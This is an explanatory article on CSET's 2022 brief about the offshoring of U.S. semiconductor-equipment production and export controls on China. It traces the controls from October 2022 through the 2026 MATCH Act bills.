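# CSET's "Preserving the Chokepoints": the offshoring of U.S. chipmaking tools and export controls on China

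## Why chipmaking tools give the United States leverage, and how the law reaches them

*Preserving the Chokepoints* is a 2022 policy brief by Andre Barbe, a World Bank consultant, and Will Hunt, a research analyst, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers the machines that make, measure and test computer chips, called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the market for advanced SME, so their governments can keep these tools out of Chinese factories. Barbe and Hunt asked whether U.S. toolmakers were placing production abroad (offshoring), and whether unilateral U.S. export controls could speed this up and so weaken Washington's hold over China's chip industry. They thought this plausible and advised Washington to act with its allies.

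A chip begins as a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, on which a factory (a "fab") builds circuits layer by layer. Deposition tools lay down thin films. Lithography tools shine light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating to print the circuit pattern. Etch tools cut the pattern into the film underneath. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Inspection and measuring tools check for defects and for errors in each layer's dimensions. A fab repeats these steps many times on each wafer, and it cannot replace a missing kind of tool by buying more of another.

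The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography. Applied Materials, the largest U.S. toolmaker, sells deposition, etch and implantation tools, among others. The other two big U.S. firms are Lam Research, which is strongest in etch and deposition, and KLA, which is strongest in inspection and measurement. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes deposition and etch tools and the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. In CSET's list of the ten largest toolmakers by revenue, four were American, four Japanese and two Dutch.

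A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut a buyer off. The clearest example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing patterns on chips, because ASML is the only firm that sells the machines. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which passes longer-wavelength light through a film of water, is older but can still make advanced chips. Its machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

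### From tools to AI chips

Barbe and Hunt took for granted a strategy from earlier CSET work. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Saif Khan (2021) argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, including the logic chips that run artificial intelligence, by withholding the means of making them. A ban on selling AI chips to China works only while China cannmake equivalents in quantity. Once Chinese fabs can, a ban mostly leaves the Chinese market to them. Because making the chips takes advanced tools, Khan put controls on tools first and controls on chips second. Under his proposal, chip sales for peaceful commercial use would continue, and the allies would cut off only uses such as military AI, surveillance and the design of nuclear weapons. The United States has controlled exports of both tools and chips since October 2022.

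The effect of a tool control depends on where governments set the cut-off. The industry labels each generation of chip, or "node", with a figure in nanometres (nm), and a smaller figure means more densely packed transistors. Khan compared four possible cut-offs.

| Controls cover nodes at or below | Tools that matter most there | Cost of the best chips outside the controls, against 5nm chips | Projected Chinese market for the affected tools, 2021 |
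|---|---|---|---|
| 45nm | Immersion DUV (predominant) | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28nm | Immersion DUV (required) | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5nm | EUV (required) | Less than twice | None |

A low cut-off does little harm to toolmakers or China, while a high one harms both more and covers nodes at which China already had fabs running. Khan judged 28nm or 16nm the more sustainable choice. At the time, China could make 14nm chips in small amounts, three generations and about six years behind the 5nm state of the art. The Dutch government had decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, which Khan estimated limited Chinese fabs to 7nm.

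China's subsidies had, if anything, deepened its need for foreign tools. Khan found that 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion went to fabs, which need equipment, and only 8 percent to tools and materials. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021), a companion CSET paper by Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson, found Chinese firms weak in almost every kind of tool, above all in lithography and inspection. The firms mainly lacked specialised components, experienced engineers, and fabs willing to run an unproven machine and report its faults. Money was a lesser obstacle, since the state probably had more to give than such a young industry could absorb. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China, and few went home. Khan expected China to need at least a decade to produce a commercial EUV machine, but did not rule out a surprise.

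No single country holds all the chokepoints. The United States does not make EUV or immersion DUV machines, and for several other kinds of tool, a Chinese buyer turned away by an American firm can try a Japanese one. Khan therefore wanted multilateral controls, applied jointly by several supplier countries, and warned that unilateral controls would push customers towards non-U.S. suppliers. Even a licence requirement that usually ends in approval could do this, because buyers dislike delay and fear refusal.

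Forty-two states currently coordinate their controls on arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new control. It also excludes several countries where U.S. toolmakers have plants. Of these, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel follow its controls closely, but Malaysia, where Lam Research built its largest plant, does not. Khan proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries, whose members should extend their controls abroad if their firms moved production outside the group. Barbe and Hunt examined that possibility a year later.

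### How a tool comes under U.S. export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An item has to be "subject to" these rules before BIS can require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, provides four main ways for that to happen (the text counts five, because it splits the last one in two):

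1. The item is in the United States, even if only passing through.
2. The item is of U.S. origin, wherever in the world it now is.
3. The item is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled U.S. parts or software. This is the *de minimis* rule.
4. The item is foreign-made but is the "direct product" of certain U.S. technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. This is the foreign direct product rule, or FDPR.

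Whether the seller of a covered item needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Offshoring matters because an item that is not covered needs no licence. If a U.S. firm makes its tools in Malaysia, they can fall outside the first two provisions, and then only the *de minimis* rule and the FDPR can bring them under U.S. control.

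The *de minimis* threshold is 25 percent of the item's value for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Suppose a U.S. firm finishes a $4 million etch tool in Malaysia for a fab in China. If the tool contains $0.8 million of controlled U.S. parts, or 20 percent of its value, the *de minimis* rule does not cover it. If it contains $1.2 million, or 30 percent, the tool is subject to U.S. rules even though it has never been in the United States.

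A tool is still exempt if the share is exactly 25 percent, or $1 million here. A firm with the 30 percent tool could therefore escape the rule by replacing $200,000 worth of its controlled U.S. parts with parts from non-U.S. suppliers, provided the price of the tool stays the same. Replacing U.S. parts, technology or suppliers in this way is called design-out. U.S. parts count as "controlled", and so towards the share, only if they would themselves need a licence for the destination. *US export controls*, by the trade-software company AEB, describes this point as very often overlooked. Two tools with the same amount of U.S. hardware can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Later amendments removed the threshold for some advanced tools bound for China.

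The FDPR can cover the 20 percent tool because it depends on how an item was made, not on its share of U.S. parts. If the Malaysian plant builds the tool from process designs that the firm's engineers drew up in California, and those designs are among the kinds of technology that the rule lists, the tool is their direct product. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already defined a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software.

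Each version of the FDPR also sets conditions on the product, the destination or the buyer. The long-standing national security version covers shipments to China, but only when both the U.S. technology and the finished tool are sensitive enough to be under national security controls. The version that BIS created in 2020 covers much less sensitive technology, but only when the goods are for a company that BIS has specially marked. In early 2022 that meant Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and its affiliates. An ordinary 20 percent etch tool sold to Huawei would have needed a licence, but neither version would have covered the same tool sold to an unmarked Chinese chipmaker. BIS later wrote a version specifically for chipmaking tools.

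Offshoring therefore has different effects under the two rules. Moving a factory abroad and switching to local suppliers can bring a tool below the *de minimis* threshold, but the FDPR still covers the tool as long as the underlying technology is American. To avoid the FDPR, a firm has to redesign the product or develop it abroad, which is slower and more expensive but would also move more of the industry's knowledge out of the United States.

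### U.S. controls up to early 2022

For most of the 2010s the law had little practical effect on tool sales to China. Lam Research's finance chief recalled that the company needed licences for its etch tools until about 2015, when the requirement ended after industry lobbying. U.S. tool exports to China doubled between 2014 and 2019. According to CSET, toolmakers filed seven licence applications in 2018, and all succeeded.

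The change began with the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of organisations that can receive covered items only under licence. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up about to begin making memory chips, went on the list, and sending it any item subject to U.S. rules then required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Barbe and Hunt date the listing to 2019, but the BIS notice, *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), took effect on 30 October 2018.

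Barbe and Hunt also attribute the listing to theft of intellectual property from a U.S. memory maker. DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* (2018) reported the ban alongside allegations that Jinhua had stolen from Micron. But the official ground, according to the Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), was that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on U.S.-origin technology, threatened the survival of American firms that supply memory chips for military systems. Barbe and Hunt judged that the listing effectively halted the company's development. Jinhua had a nearly finished fab but could not do without American tools.

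Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019, was harder to reach because it designed many of its own chips and had them made by foreign foundries, which are fabs that manufacture to other firms' designs. A chip from a foundry in Taiwan was usually not subject to U.S. rules. BIS closed part of this gap a year later with the new version of the FDPR. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2020), the rule covered a chip that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's design if equipment essential to its production was itself the direct product of listed U.S. technology, whether that equipment had been built in the United States or abroad. In August 2020 BIS widened the rule again so that it applied regardless of who had designed the chip.

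In this case, the tools gave Washington power over the chips made with them, because nearly every advanced foundry used American equipment. To keep Huawei as a customer without a licence, a foundry would have had to remove that equipment, and none could do so quickly. Over time, though, the rule gives foundries a reason to prefer tools free of U.S. technology, and toolmakers a reason to offer them.

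Another measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), took effect on 29 June and tightened an existing licence requirement for China, Russia and Venezuela. (Barbe and Hunt add Cuba, which the notice does not name, though they note that a separate embargo makes its inclusion irrelevant.) For China, the requirement had covered goods on the rule's list only if they were for a military use. It now also covered any listed goods going to a military user, whatever the purpose. The measure also added two broad categories of less sensitive chipmaking and testing equipment to the list. Sellers had to check much more carefully who their Chinese customers were, but the three big U.S. toolmakers told investors that they expected little effect on their business.

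On 18 December 2020 BIS placed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List, citing its ties to the Chinese military, but on far milder terms than Jinhua. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China*, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV, and review everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" left a large gap in the presumption of denial, because many deposition, etch and inspection tools work across several generations of chip, and a machine that is useful at both 28nm and 7nm is not uniquely required for either. Dorsey & Whitney's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) noted that SMIC could still import U.S. technology for chips above the 10nm line. In *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard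 thought BIS might treat SMIC as it had been treating Huawei, requiring licences for everything but granting most of them.

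## What the 2022 brief found and advised

Andre Barbe is a trade economist. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he had worked for the U.S. International Trade Commission and the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and had co-written papers on offshoring and on trade in the American chip industry. Will Hunt was a doctoral student in political science at Berkeley and studied the chip workforce and supply chains at CSET. Both later worked on chip policy in government, Hunt as an adviser to the Commerce Department's CHIPS Office, according to CSET, and Barbe for the Senate Commerce Committee, according to TechCongress' *Andre Barbe*.

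"Preserving the Chokepoints" came out in 2022, after early March, when BIS published the wartime export rules on Russia that the brief cites. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act later that year, in August. The act provided $52 billion in subsidies for the U.S. chip industry, according to CSET. The brief also preceded the broad export controls of October 2022, so Barbe and Hunt could observe toolmakers only under the narrower controls of the preceding years.

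### Where the toolmakers had their factories

Barbe and Hunt listed the factories of the ten largest toolmakers, mostly from annual reports and company websites. All ten firms had plants outside their home countries. The three big American firms had plants in ten places abroad, including Singapore, Israel, Malaysia, Austria and China. The list gives no quantities, so it doesn't distinguish a small workshop from a main plant. For Teradyne, a U.S. maker of chip-testing machines, and Japan's SCREEN, the only entry is "global".

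One figure in the brief comes from Applied Materials' website, where the company said that its Singapore site, which opened in 2010, accounted for about half of its worldwide production of chipmaking tools. Barbe and Hunt warn in an endnote that Applied did not make clear whether it was measuring production by sales value or in some other way. Half the machines could account for much more or less than half the revenue. Neither figure would measure how much of each machine's value came from American parts, which the *de minimis* rule depends on.

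Lam Research opened its Malaysian plant in 2021. The company told SEMI, an industry association, that it planned to have 700,000 square feet there and would work on its whole range of leading-edge products. More than a third of Lam's manufacturing was to go to Malaysia, according to SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia*.

Barbe and Hunt used the annual filings in which listed U.S. companies describe their main properties to calculate how much of each firm's reported floor space was overseas in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Applied's overseas share rose from 13 percent in 2005 to 40 percent in 2020, and KLA's rose from zero to 67 percent. Lam does not report the figures.

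Floor space is a rough guide to output. Applied said Singapore alone supplied about half of its production, yet all its foreign sites together made up only 40 percent of its floor space. The filings also varied in detail from year to year. Barbe and Hunt counted only manufacturing buildings when the firms identified them, but the totals for other years may include offices and service centres. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from changes in reporting.

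Trade statistics were less alarming. Barbe and Hunt took export figures from the United Nations' Comtrade database for three customs categories: machines for making semiconductor devices, instruments for measuring and checking them, and optical instruments for inspecting them. They left out categories that mix chipmaking tools with many other goods. Comtrade assigns exports to the country of manufacture, regardless of where the firm is based, so a machine that Applied builds in Singapore counts as Singaporean. The United States and Japan tied as the largest exporters in 2020, and together with the Netherlands they accounted for most of the world's exports. Singapore's exports had grown only as fast as the market, so its share was the same in 2020 as in 2015.

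Export figures leave out tools that firms sell at home, so they understate production in the United States and Japan, which both have fabs. They also lag investment by years, and Lam's Malaysian plant opened after the data end. The figures also describe countries, whereas the brief is about firms. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing machines, all have factories in the United States, and their exports from those factories count as American. U.S. exports could therefore hold steady while U.S. firms moved work abroad, if foreign firms exported more from the United States.

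Barbe and Hunt suggest two reasons why floor space had moved abroad so much while export shares had not. Recent investments might not yet show up in exports, and American firms might be offshoring more than their rivals. Reviewers who knew the industry told them that Dutch firms offshored very little and American firms more. The two measures also cover different periods, which Barbe and Hunt do not discuss. The floor-space comparison begins in 2005 and the export comparison in 2015, when Applied had already been building tools in Singapore for five years. Much of that plant's effect on Singapore's export share could have come before the export comparison starts.

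Barbe and Hunt concluded that some offshoring was taking place but that most production remained in the three leading countries. Their data show that most exports came from those countries but leave out domestic sales, so the claim about production is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since adding domestic sales would probably raise the American and Japanese totals.

### Why firms went abroad

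To identify motives for offshoring, Barbe and Hunt relied on public statements by the four largest U.S. toolmakers. They grouped these statements into five categories: talent, nearness to customers and suppliers, foreign government support, business infrastructure, and the purchase of a foreign company.

| Firm | Motives recorded | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | All except talent | Singapore plant near East Asian customers; Israeli research centre that came with two purchases in the mid-1990s |
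| Lam Research | All five | Purchases in Austria and Taiwan; a South Korean site that the provincial government wanted; the Malaysian plant |
| KLA | Talent, nearness, purchases | Israel for its engineers; Singapore for its customers |
| Teradyne | Talent, purchases | A plant in Japan, rebuilt after an earthquake to keep its engineers; purchase of a Danish robotics firm |

Being near customers matters partly because the machines are large and expensive to ship. Talent can matter more than taxes. Ken Levy, KLA's founder, said the company could have had much better tax deals elsewhere but chose Israel for its people. Several reviewers told Barbe and Hunt that a U.S. shortage of scientists and engineers had pushed toolmakers to invest overseas.

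Barbe and Hunt acknowledge that such statements are self-serving and do not represent the whole industry. Their examples also mix different kinds of investment. Applied's centre in Israel does research and development, and the article they cite for Lam's expansion in Austria is about a second research laboratory. Universal Robots, the Danish company Teradyne bought, does not make chipmaking tools. The difference between factories and laboratories matters for export controls because moving a factory abroad does not free a tool from the FDPR, but moving the design work may.

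The brief has no separate heading for cost, although companies have obvious reasons to care about it. Tim Archer, Lam's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by SemiAnalysis that Lam chose Malaysia because it was closer to customers and cheaper. Lam was also bringing its suppliers along. If many of them settle in Malaysia, the American content of Lam's tools will fall for reasons unrelated to export controls, and some tools could drop below the *de minimis* threshold without anyone intending it.

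### What the executives said about export controls

Barbe and Hunt found no toolmaker that had publicly given trade restrictions as a reason for building abroad. In an endnote, they explain why this is weak evidence. Restrictions had been a serious concern only since 2018, so they could not have motivated the older plants, and a firm that wanted to avoid controls might not admit it, since that would invite Washington to close the loophole.

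Lam's Malaysian plant is the hardest case to judge because the company announced it in 2020, after trade tensions had begun. Barbe and Hunt note this timing but discount the tensions, attributing the decision to talent and infrastructure. The tensions could still have been a motive. Archer's remarks provide a good commercial explanation, but Lam could have wanted both lower costs and more freedom from U.S. rules.

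Up to 2019, the four companies' annual reports mentioned trade disputes in general terms. Barbe and Hunt found that all four devoted at least a paragraph of their 2020 reports to the controls against Huawei and other Chinese companies. In a news release, Applied Materials also listed the rules of 28 April 2020, which tightened controls on military users, as a risk. Companies list many risks that never affect their decisions, so these passages are evidence of concern but weak evidence of plans.

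Barbe and Hunt's endnotes cite more telling remarks, which executives made in the weeks after those rules appeared. On KLA's 5 May earnings call (KLA, 2020), chief executive Rick Wallace said that the similarity of the company's sites gave it flexibility, and that it had moved more work to Israel and Singapore over time. Gary Dickerson of Applied Materials (2020) told a conference on 27 May that in many cases the company built the same products in Singapore and Austin, Texas. On 3 June, Doug Bettinger, finance chief of Lam Research (2020), said "we could move things over a period of time" if that made sense.

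Barbe and Hunt conclude from these remarks that all three firms could shift production abroad to keep supplying Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List. They go further in their conclusion, writing that toolmakers had "expressed willingness" to move in response to new unilateral controls. The quotations do not quite support this. None of them mentions the Entity List. Wallace spoke of customer needs, supply chains and staffing, and Dickerson of keeping the business running through events such as COVID-19. Given the date, investors may well have had export controls in mind, but the executives described only an ability to move, and Bettinger expected even that to take time.

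On the same May call, KLA's finance chief, Bren Higgins, said the new rules did not affect most of KLA's business because most of its products "are manufactured and assembled outside of the United States". This is the best evidence in the brief. It is consistent with KLA having 67 percent of its floor space overseas, and it means that at least one big toolmaker considered itself largely out of reach of a new U.S. rule because of where its factories were. However, KLA had built up that capacity over many years, so the remark does not show that the rule caused any offshoring. Applied's executives also expected little disruption, but they attributed this to their plans for complying.

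### The argument against acting alone

U.S., Dutch and Japanese firms hold over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking tools, according to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*. But these firms build some of their machines abroad, and ordinary U.S. export controls can miss the ones American firms make there.

Suppose Washington alone stops sales of a certain etch tool to a Chinese fab. A firm that builds the tool only in Texas loses the order, but a competitor with a second production line in Singapore can still fill it from there, as long as the tool stays within the *de minimis* threshold. The Texan firm now has a reason to build a plant abroad. If it does, the United States loses some of its leverage over China and becomes more dependent on other countries for machines that its own chipmakers need.

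Washington can block the Singapore shipment with the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Barbe and Hunt accept that this works in the short run but argue that over the long run it encourages companies to design out the U.S. technology on which the rule depends. The government would then keep its control for only a few years.

Multilateral controls weaken both incentives. If Japan, the Netherlands and the other countries that make these tools impose the same restriction, a firm gains little by moving its factory to one of them or by buying its technology there. Barbe and Hunt, like Khan, thought the Wassenaar Arrangement too unwieldy to coordinate such controls and wanted a smaller group that could act faster.

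The evidence supports the start of this argument better than the rest. Barbe and Hunt show that American toolmakers had substantial capacity abroad, and Higgins's remark confirms that this capacity could blunt a U.S. rule. They call it plausible that new unilateral controls would lead to more offshoring, but admit that it was too early to know. They give no example of design-out and no estimate of how long it would take. The timing matters because a control that took firms a decade to work around might be worth having, while one that took them two years probably would not be.

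The remedy in "Preserving the Chokepoints" also needs more detail. Applied and KLA make tools in Singapore and Israel, and Lam makes them in Malaysia. An agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not automatically cover shipments from these countries. The members would have to persuade the host governments to join, or apply their own rules abroad, as Khan had proposed. Applying rules abroad would bring back something like the FDPR, but with less risk that firms would design out American technology, because the Japanese and Dutch alternatives would be controlled too.

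Press coverage dropped some of these qualifications. According to the opening lines of an article in The Register, a technology news site, which CSET reproduced, the brief's central theme was that sanctions might be driving more chipmaking offshore and so failing in their purpose. But Barbe and Hunt were writing about making tools, not chips, and had concluded that trade tensions did not appear to be the main cause of offshoring so far. The Register also described the aim of the sanctions as keeping China reliant on democracies for chipmaking technology, whereas Barbe and Hunt saw the aim as keeping China reliant on them for chips, and withholding the tools as a way to do that.

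### The four recommendations

Two of the recommendations addressed the commercial reasons for going abroad and would make sense even if export controls had no effect on where firms build. One was to fund the CHIPS for America Act, a programme of subsidies for U.S. chip production that Congress had created but not yet funded. Toolmakers had followed their customers to East Asia, so Barbe and Hunt expected that more fabs in the United States would draw some of them back. They did not estimate the size of this indirect effect. It would depend on how much the new American fabs bought compared with those in Taiwan, South Korea and China, which would remain large customers.

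Barbe and Hunt also wanted Congress to support toolmaking itself, through training, immigration and direct incentives. They backed a provision in the America COMPETES Act of 2022, then a bill, that would exempt people with doctorates in certain scientific and technical fields from the cap on green cards. They asked Congress to consider tax credits for toolmakers under two other proposals, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors Act and the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Research funding could also help if it produced more American start-ups in the field.

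Of these measures, the brief's own evidence best supports the ones on talent, since KLA went to Israel despite better tax offers elsewhere. They would also become more necessary if the subsidies for fabs succeeded. According to CSET, Hunt estimated that eight new U.S. fabs would need about 13,000 more engineers and software developers, and that at least 3,500 foreign-born workers would have to help staff them. Toolmakers would compete for many of the same people.

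Barbe and Hunt said a new multilateral export control regime was urgently needed. The United States, Japan and a few other allies were already discussing one, and CSET reported that Emily Weinstein, another of its researchers, also proposed a new regime in testimony to a U.S. commission on China. Agreeing on a common list of tools would have been only part of the task. According to CSET, the allies did not yet coordinate well on enforcing their existing controls and often granted licences to ship tools to China.

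The remaining recommendation was to avoid unilateral controls on chipmaking tools. Barbe and Hunt made no exception for emergencies or temporary measures. They did not discuss what Washington should do if the allies refused to join or took years to agree, or whether acting first might help persuade them.

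## The controls that followed, October 2022 to December 2026

Against Barbe and Hunt's advice, BIS imposed broad controls on China's chip industry on 7 October 2022, within months of their brief, without waiting for Japan or the Netherlands. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) was an early defence of that decision. Kevin Wolf, whom Barbe and Hunt thank in their brief, had been responsible for export controls at the Commerce Department, and Martijn Rasser was a technology-policy analyst.

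### October 2022: acting before the allies

The new rules barred U.S. firms from shipping to China, without a licence, certain machines for making advanced logic chips. The restriction covered only American-made machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, so it mainly affected Applied Materials and Lam Research. BIS also barred exports to China of U.S.-origin parts, software and technology for building chipmaking tools of any kind, including tools for older chips. This ban targeted Chinese toolmakers but did not cover foreign-made parts shipped from outside the United States.

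The restriction on services mattered most for offshoring. "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, could no longer support Chinese fabs that made advanced chips without a licence. This included installing, repairing or upgrading machines. BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips of 16/14nm or below, working memory (DRAM) of 18nm or below, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. According to Rasser and Wolf, U.S. persons needed a licence even to authorise the delivery of a foreign-made machine that no other U.S. rule covered.

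Before October 2022, a U.S. firm could build an etch tool in Singapore with so few American parts that it fell below the *de minimis* threshold, then sell it to an advanced Chinese fab that was not on the Entity List. Afterwards, an American manager could not approve the sale without a licence, so the firm would have had to remove its American staff from the transaction as well as move the factory. BIS made this change without extending the FDPR to chipmaking tools, although it applied that rule to AI chips and supercomputers in the same package.

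Japanese and Dutch engineers working for their own countries' companies could still service the same fabs. Japan's Tokyo Electron and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools separate from ASML, could develop substitutes for the American machines within months. Rasser and Wolf warned that Chinese chipmakers might be buying these substitutes by 2023. This was the loss of sales that Barbe and Hunt had feared, except that the orders would go to foreign rivals rather than to American factories abroad.

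Rasser and Wolf accepted the risk but thought the timing was right. U.S. officials had been talking to the Dutch and Japanese governments since President Biden took office in January 2021, without reaching agreement. The Dutch already blocked exports of EUV machines but saw a weaker security case for restricting tools that mostly made commercial chips. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to act unless the Dutch did. By restricting its own companies first, Washington could show both governments that it was willing to bear some of the burden. Waiting also had a downside, since more powerful AI chips were about to reach the market and Chinese fabs were learning from American equipment.

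Rasser and Wolf's case depended on the allies following quickly. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said an agreement could take up to nine months.

### 2023 and 2024: the allies follow part of the way

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. In July Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules.

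Both allies had therefore acted within a year of the American controls. That fits Rasser and Wolf's argument but does not prove it, because the talks were already well under way and might have succeeded anyway. The United States also acted alone for less than a year, which is hardly enough time for a toolmaker to plan, build and staff a new foreign plant.

The allied controls were narrower than the American ones, and the largest gap was in servicing. Advanced tools need constant calibration and replacement parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs for this work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published in 2026, reports that both companies could still service advanced machines in Chinese fabs, including machines they could no longer sell there. The American toolmakers Applied, Lam and KLA could not service advanced machines in those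 fabs. The allies also did not adopt an equivalent of the American ban on supplying parts to Chinese toolmakers.

The Dutch rules of 2023 left another gap by omitting two older ASML lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which can help make advanced chips if a fab prints the same layer several times. In October 2023 BIS removed the *de minimis* threshold for such machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs, unless the exporting country had its own control. One controlled American part was then enough to bring a Dutch machine under U.S. rules. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for both models, so ASML could apply to it instead of to the U.S. government.

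Governments kept their own lists and made their own licensing decisions, rather than forming the kind of formal regime that Barbe and Hunt wanted. The nearest thing to a regime was a licence exception that BIS created in September 2024 for quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and a few other technologies. It let countries that adopted equivalent controls receive these items from the United States without individual licences. This rewarded governments for matching American rules but created no common body to agree on them.

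### December 2024: tools made in Singapore and Malaysia

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the FDPR to chipmaking tools. One new version of the rule covered specified advanced tools bound for anywhere in China. Another covered a wider range of tools, but only for certain Chinese companies that BIS had marked on the Entity List. On the same day BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers.

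The new versions applied much more broadly. A foreign-made tool could now come under U.S. rules merely because it contained a chip from a plant that used American equipment. Nearly every chip plant uses American equipment, and nearly every modern machine contains chips. BIS also removed the *de minimis* threshold for many of these tools if they contained American chips.

BIS exempted tools shipped from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, but not Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. The rule therefore covered tools from the places where Applied, KLA and Lam had built much of their foreign capacity, while Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep shipping from home under their own governments' rules.

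For the listed tools, this largely closed the route that Barbe and Hunt had described. Lam could not avoid U.S. control of an advanced etch tool by building it in Malaysia, however many of its parts came from local suppliers. But BIS closed the route with the instrument that Barbe and Hunt had expected to encourage design-out. The chip test makes design-out much harder than it looked in 2022 because, besides redesigning the tool, a toolmaker would have to replace every chip in it that came from a plant with American equipment.

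The exemptions also changed which foreign locations were attractive. Under the new versions of the FDPR, a plant making the listed tools in Singapore had no advantage over one in Texas, but a plant in Austria or Japan might have had one. An American company in either country would still have faced the host country's controls, and its American staff would have needed licences to supply advanced Chinese fabs.

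BIS had revised its chip controls every year since 2022, but then stopped. According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration made no substantive update to the tool controls after December 2024 and considered relaxing some of the existing chip controls. Members of Congress from both parties tried to revise the controls themselves.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill contained two kinds of restriction.

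The first was a ban on selling certain tools to anyone in China. It covered tools and components that China did not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill named all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance, along with three more specialised kinds of tool:

- cryogenic etch tools, which cut at very low temperatures
- tools that lay down cobalt
- tools for making electrical connections vertically through a chip.

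Existing fabs in China that belonged to foreign companies would be exempt.

The other restriction would stop particular companies from receiving almost any tool, part or service within reach of U.S. law. It covered Huawei, the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. It also covered the affiliates and joint-venture partners of all these firms, and other Chinese-owned fabs making advanced chips. Under the Entity List, officials assess each affiliate separately and can choose to grant licences. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* points out that the bill would remove that choice and automatically cover any subsidiary the named companies set up later.

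The timetable for allies worked as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments would list the tools and facilities that it covered. They would also start negotiating at once with the other countries that made such tools.
2. By day 150, the United States would apply the full restrictions to its own companies, whether or not any ally had agreed.
3. By the same day, officials would certify that every allied supplier had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not.
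4. The United States would then extend its own rules to tools from the countries named. It could do this directly, much as under the FDPR, or by restricting the use of essential American components.
5. Officials could lift these controls once a country complied, and would have to restore them within 60 days if it later weakened its rules.

To support the fourth step, the bill defined U.S. jurisdiction broadly. Any amount of controlled American content would be enough to establish it, and so would a chip presumed to come from American technology or equipment. Japan and the Netherlands would in effect keep the exemption BIS gave them in December 2024 only if they matched the American controls.

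The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. It called a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", the most sustainable way to align controls. Before extending U.S. rules to a country's tools, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially harm national security. A Chinese tool would count as equal to the market leader's only if advanced chipmakers outside China preferred it or were indifferent between the two.

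The sponsors of the House version then removed some restrictions after objections from allies and U.S. companies but kept the countrywide limit on immersion DUV machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft of 16 April dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, a market that Lam and Tokyo Electron dominate, and softened the rules on servicing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in committee on 22 April, also gave allies more time.

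| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to supply restricted facilities | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
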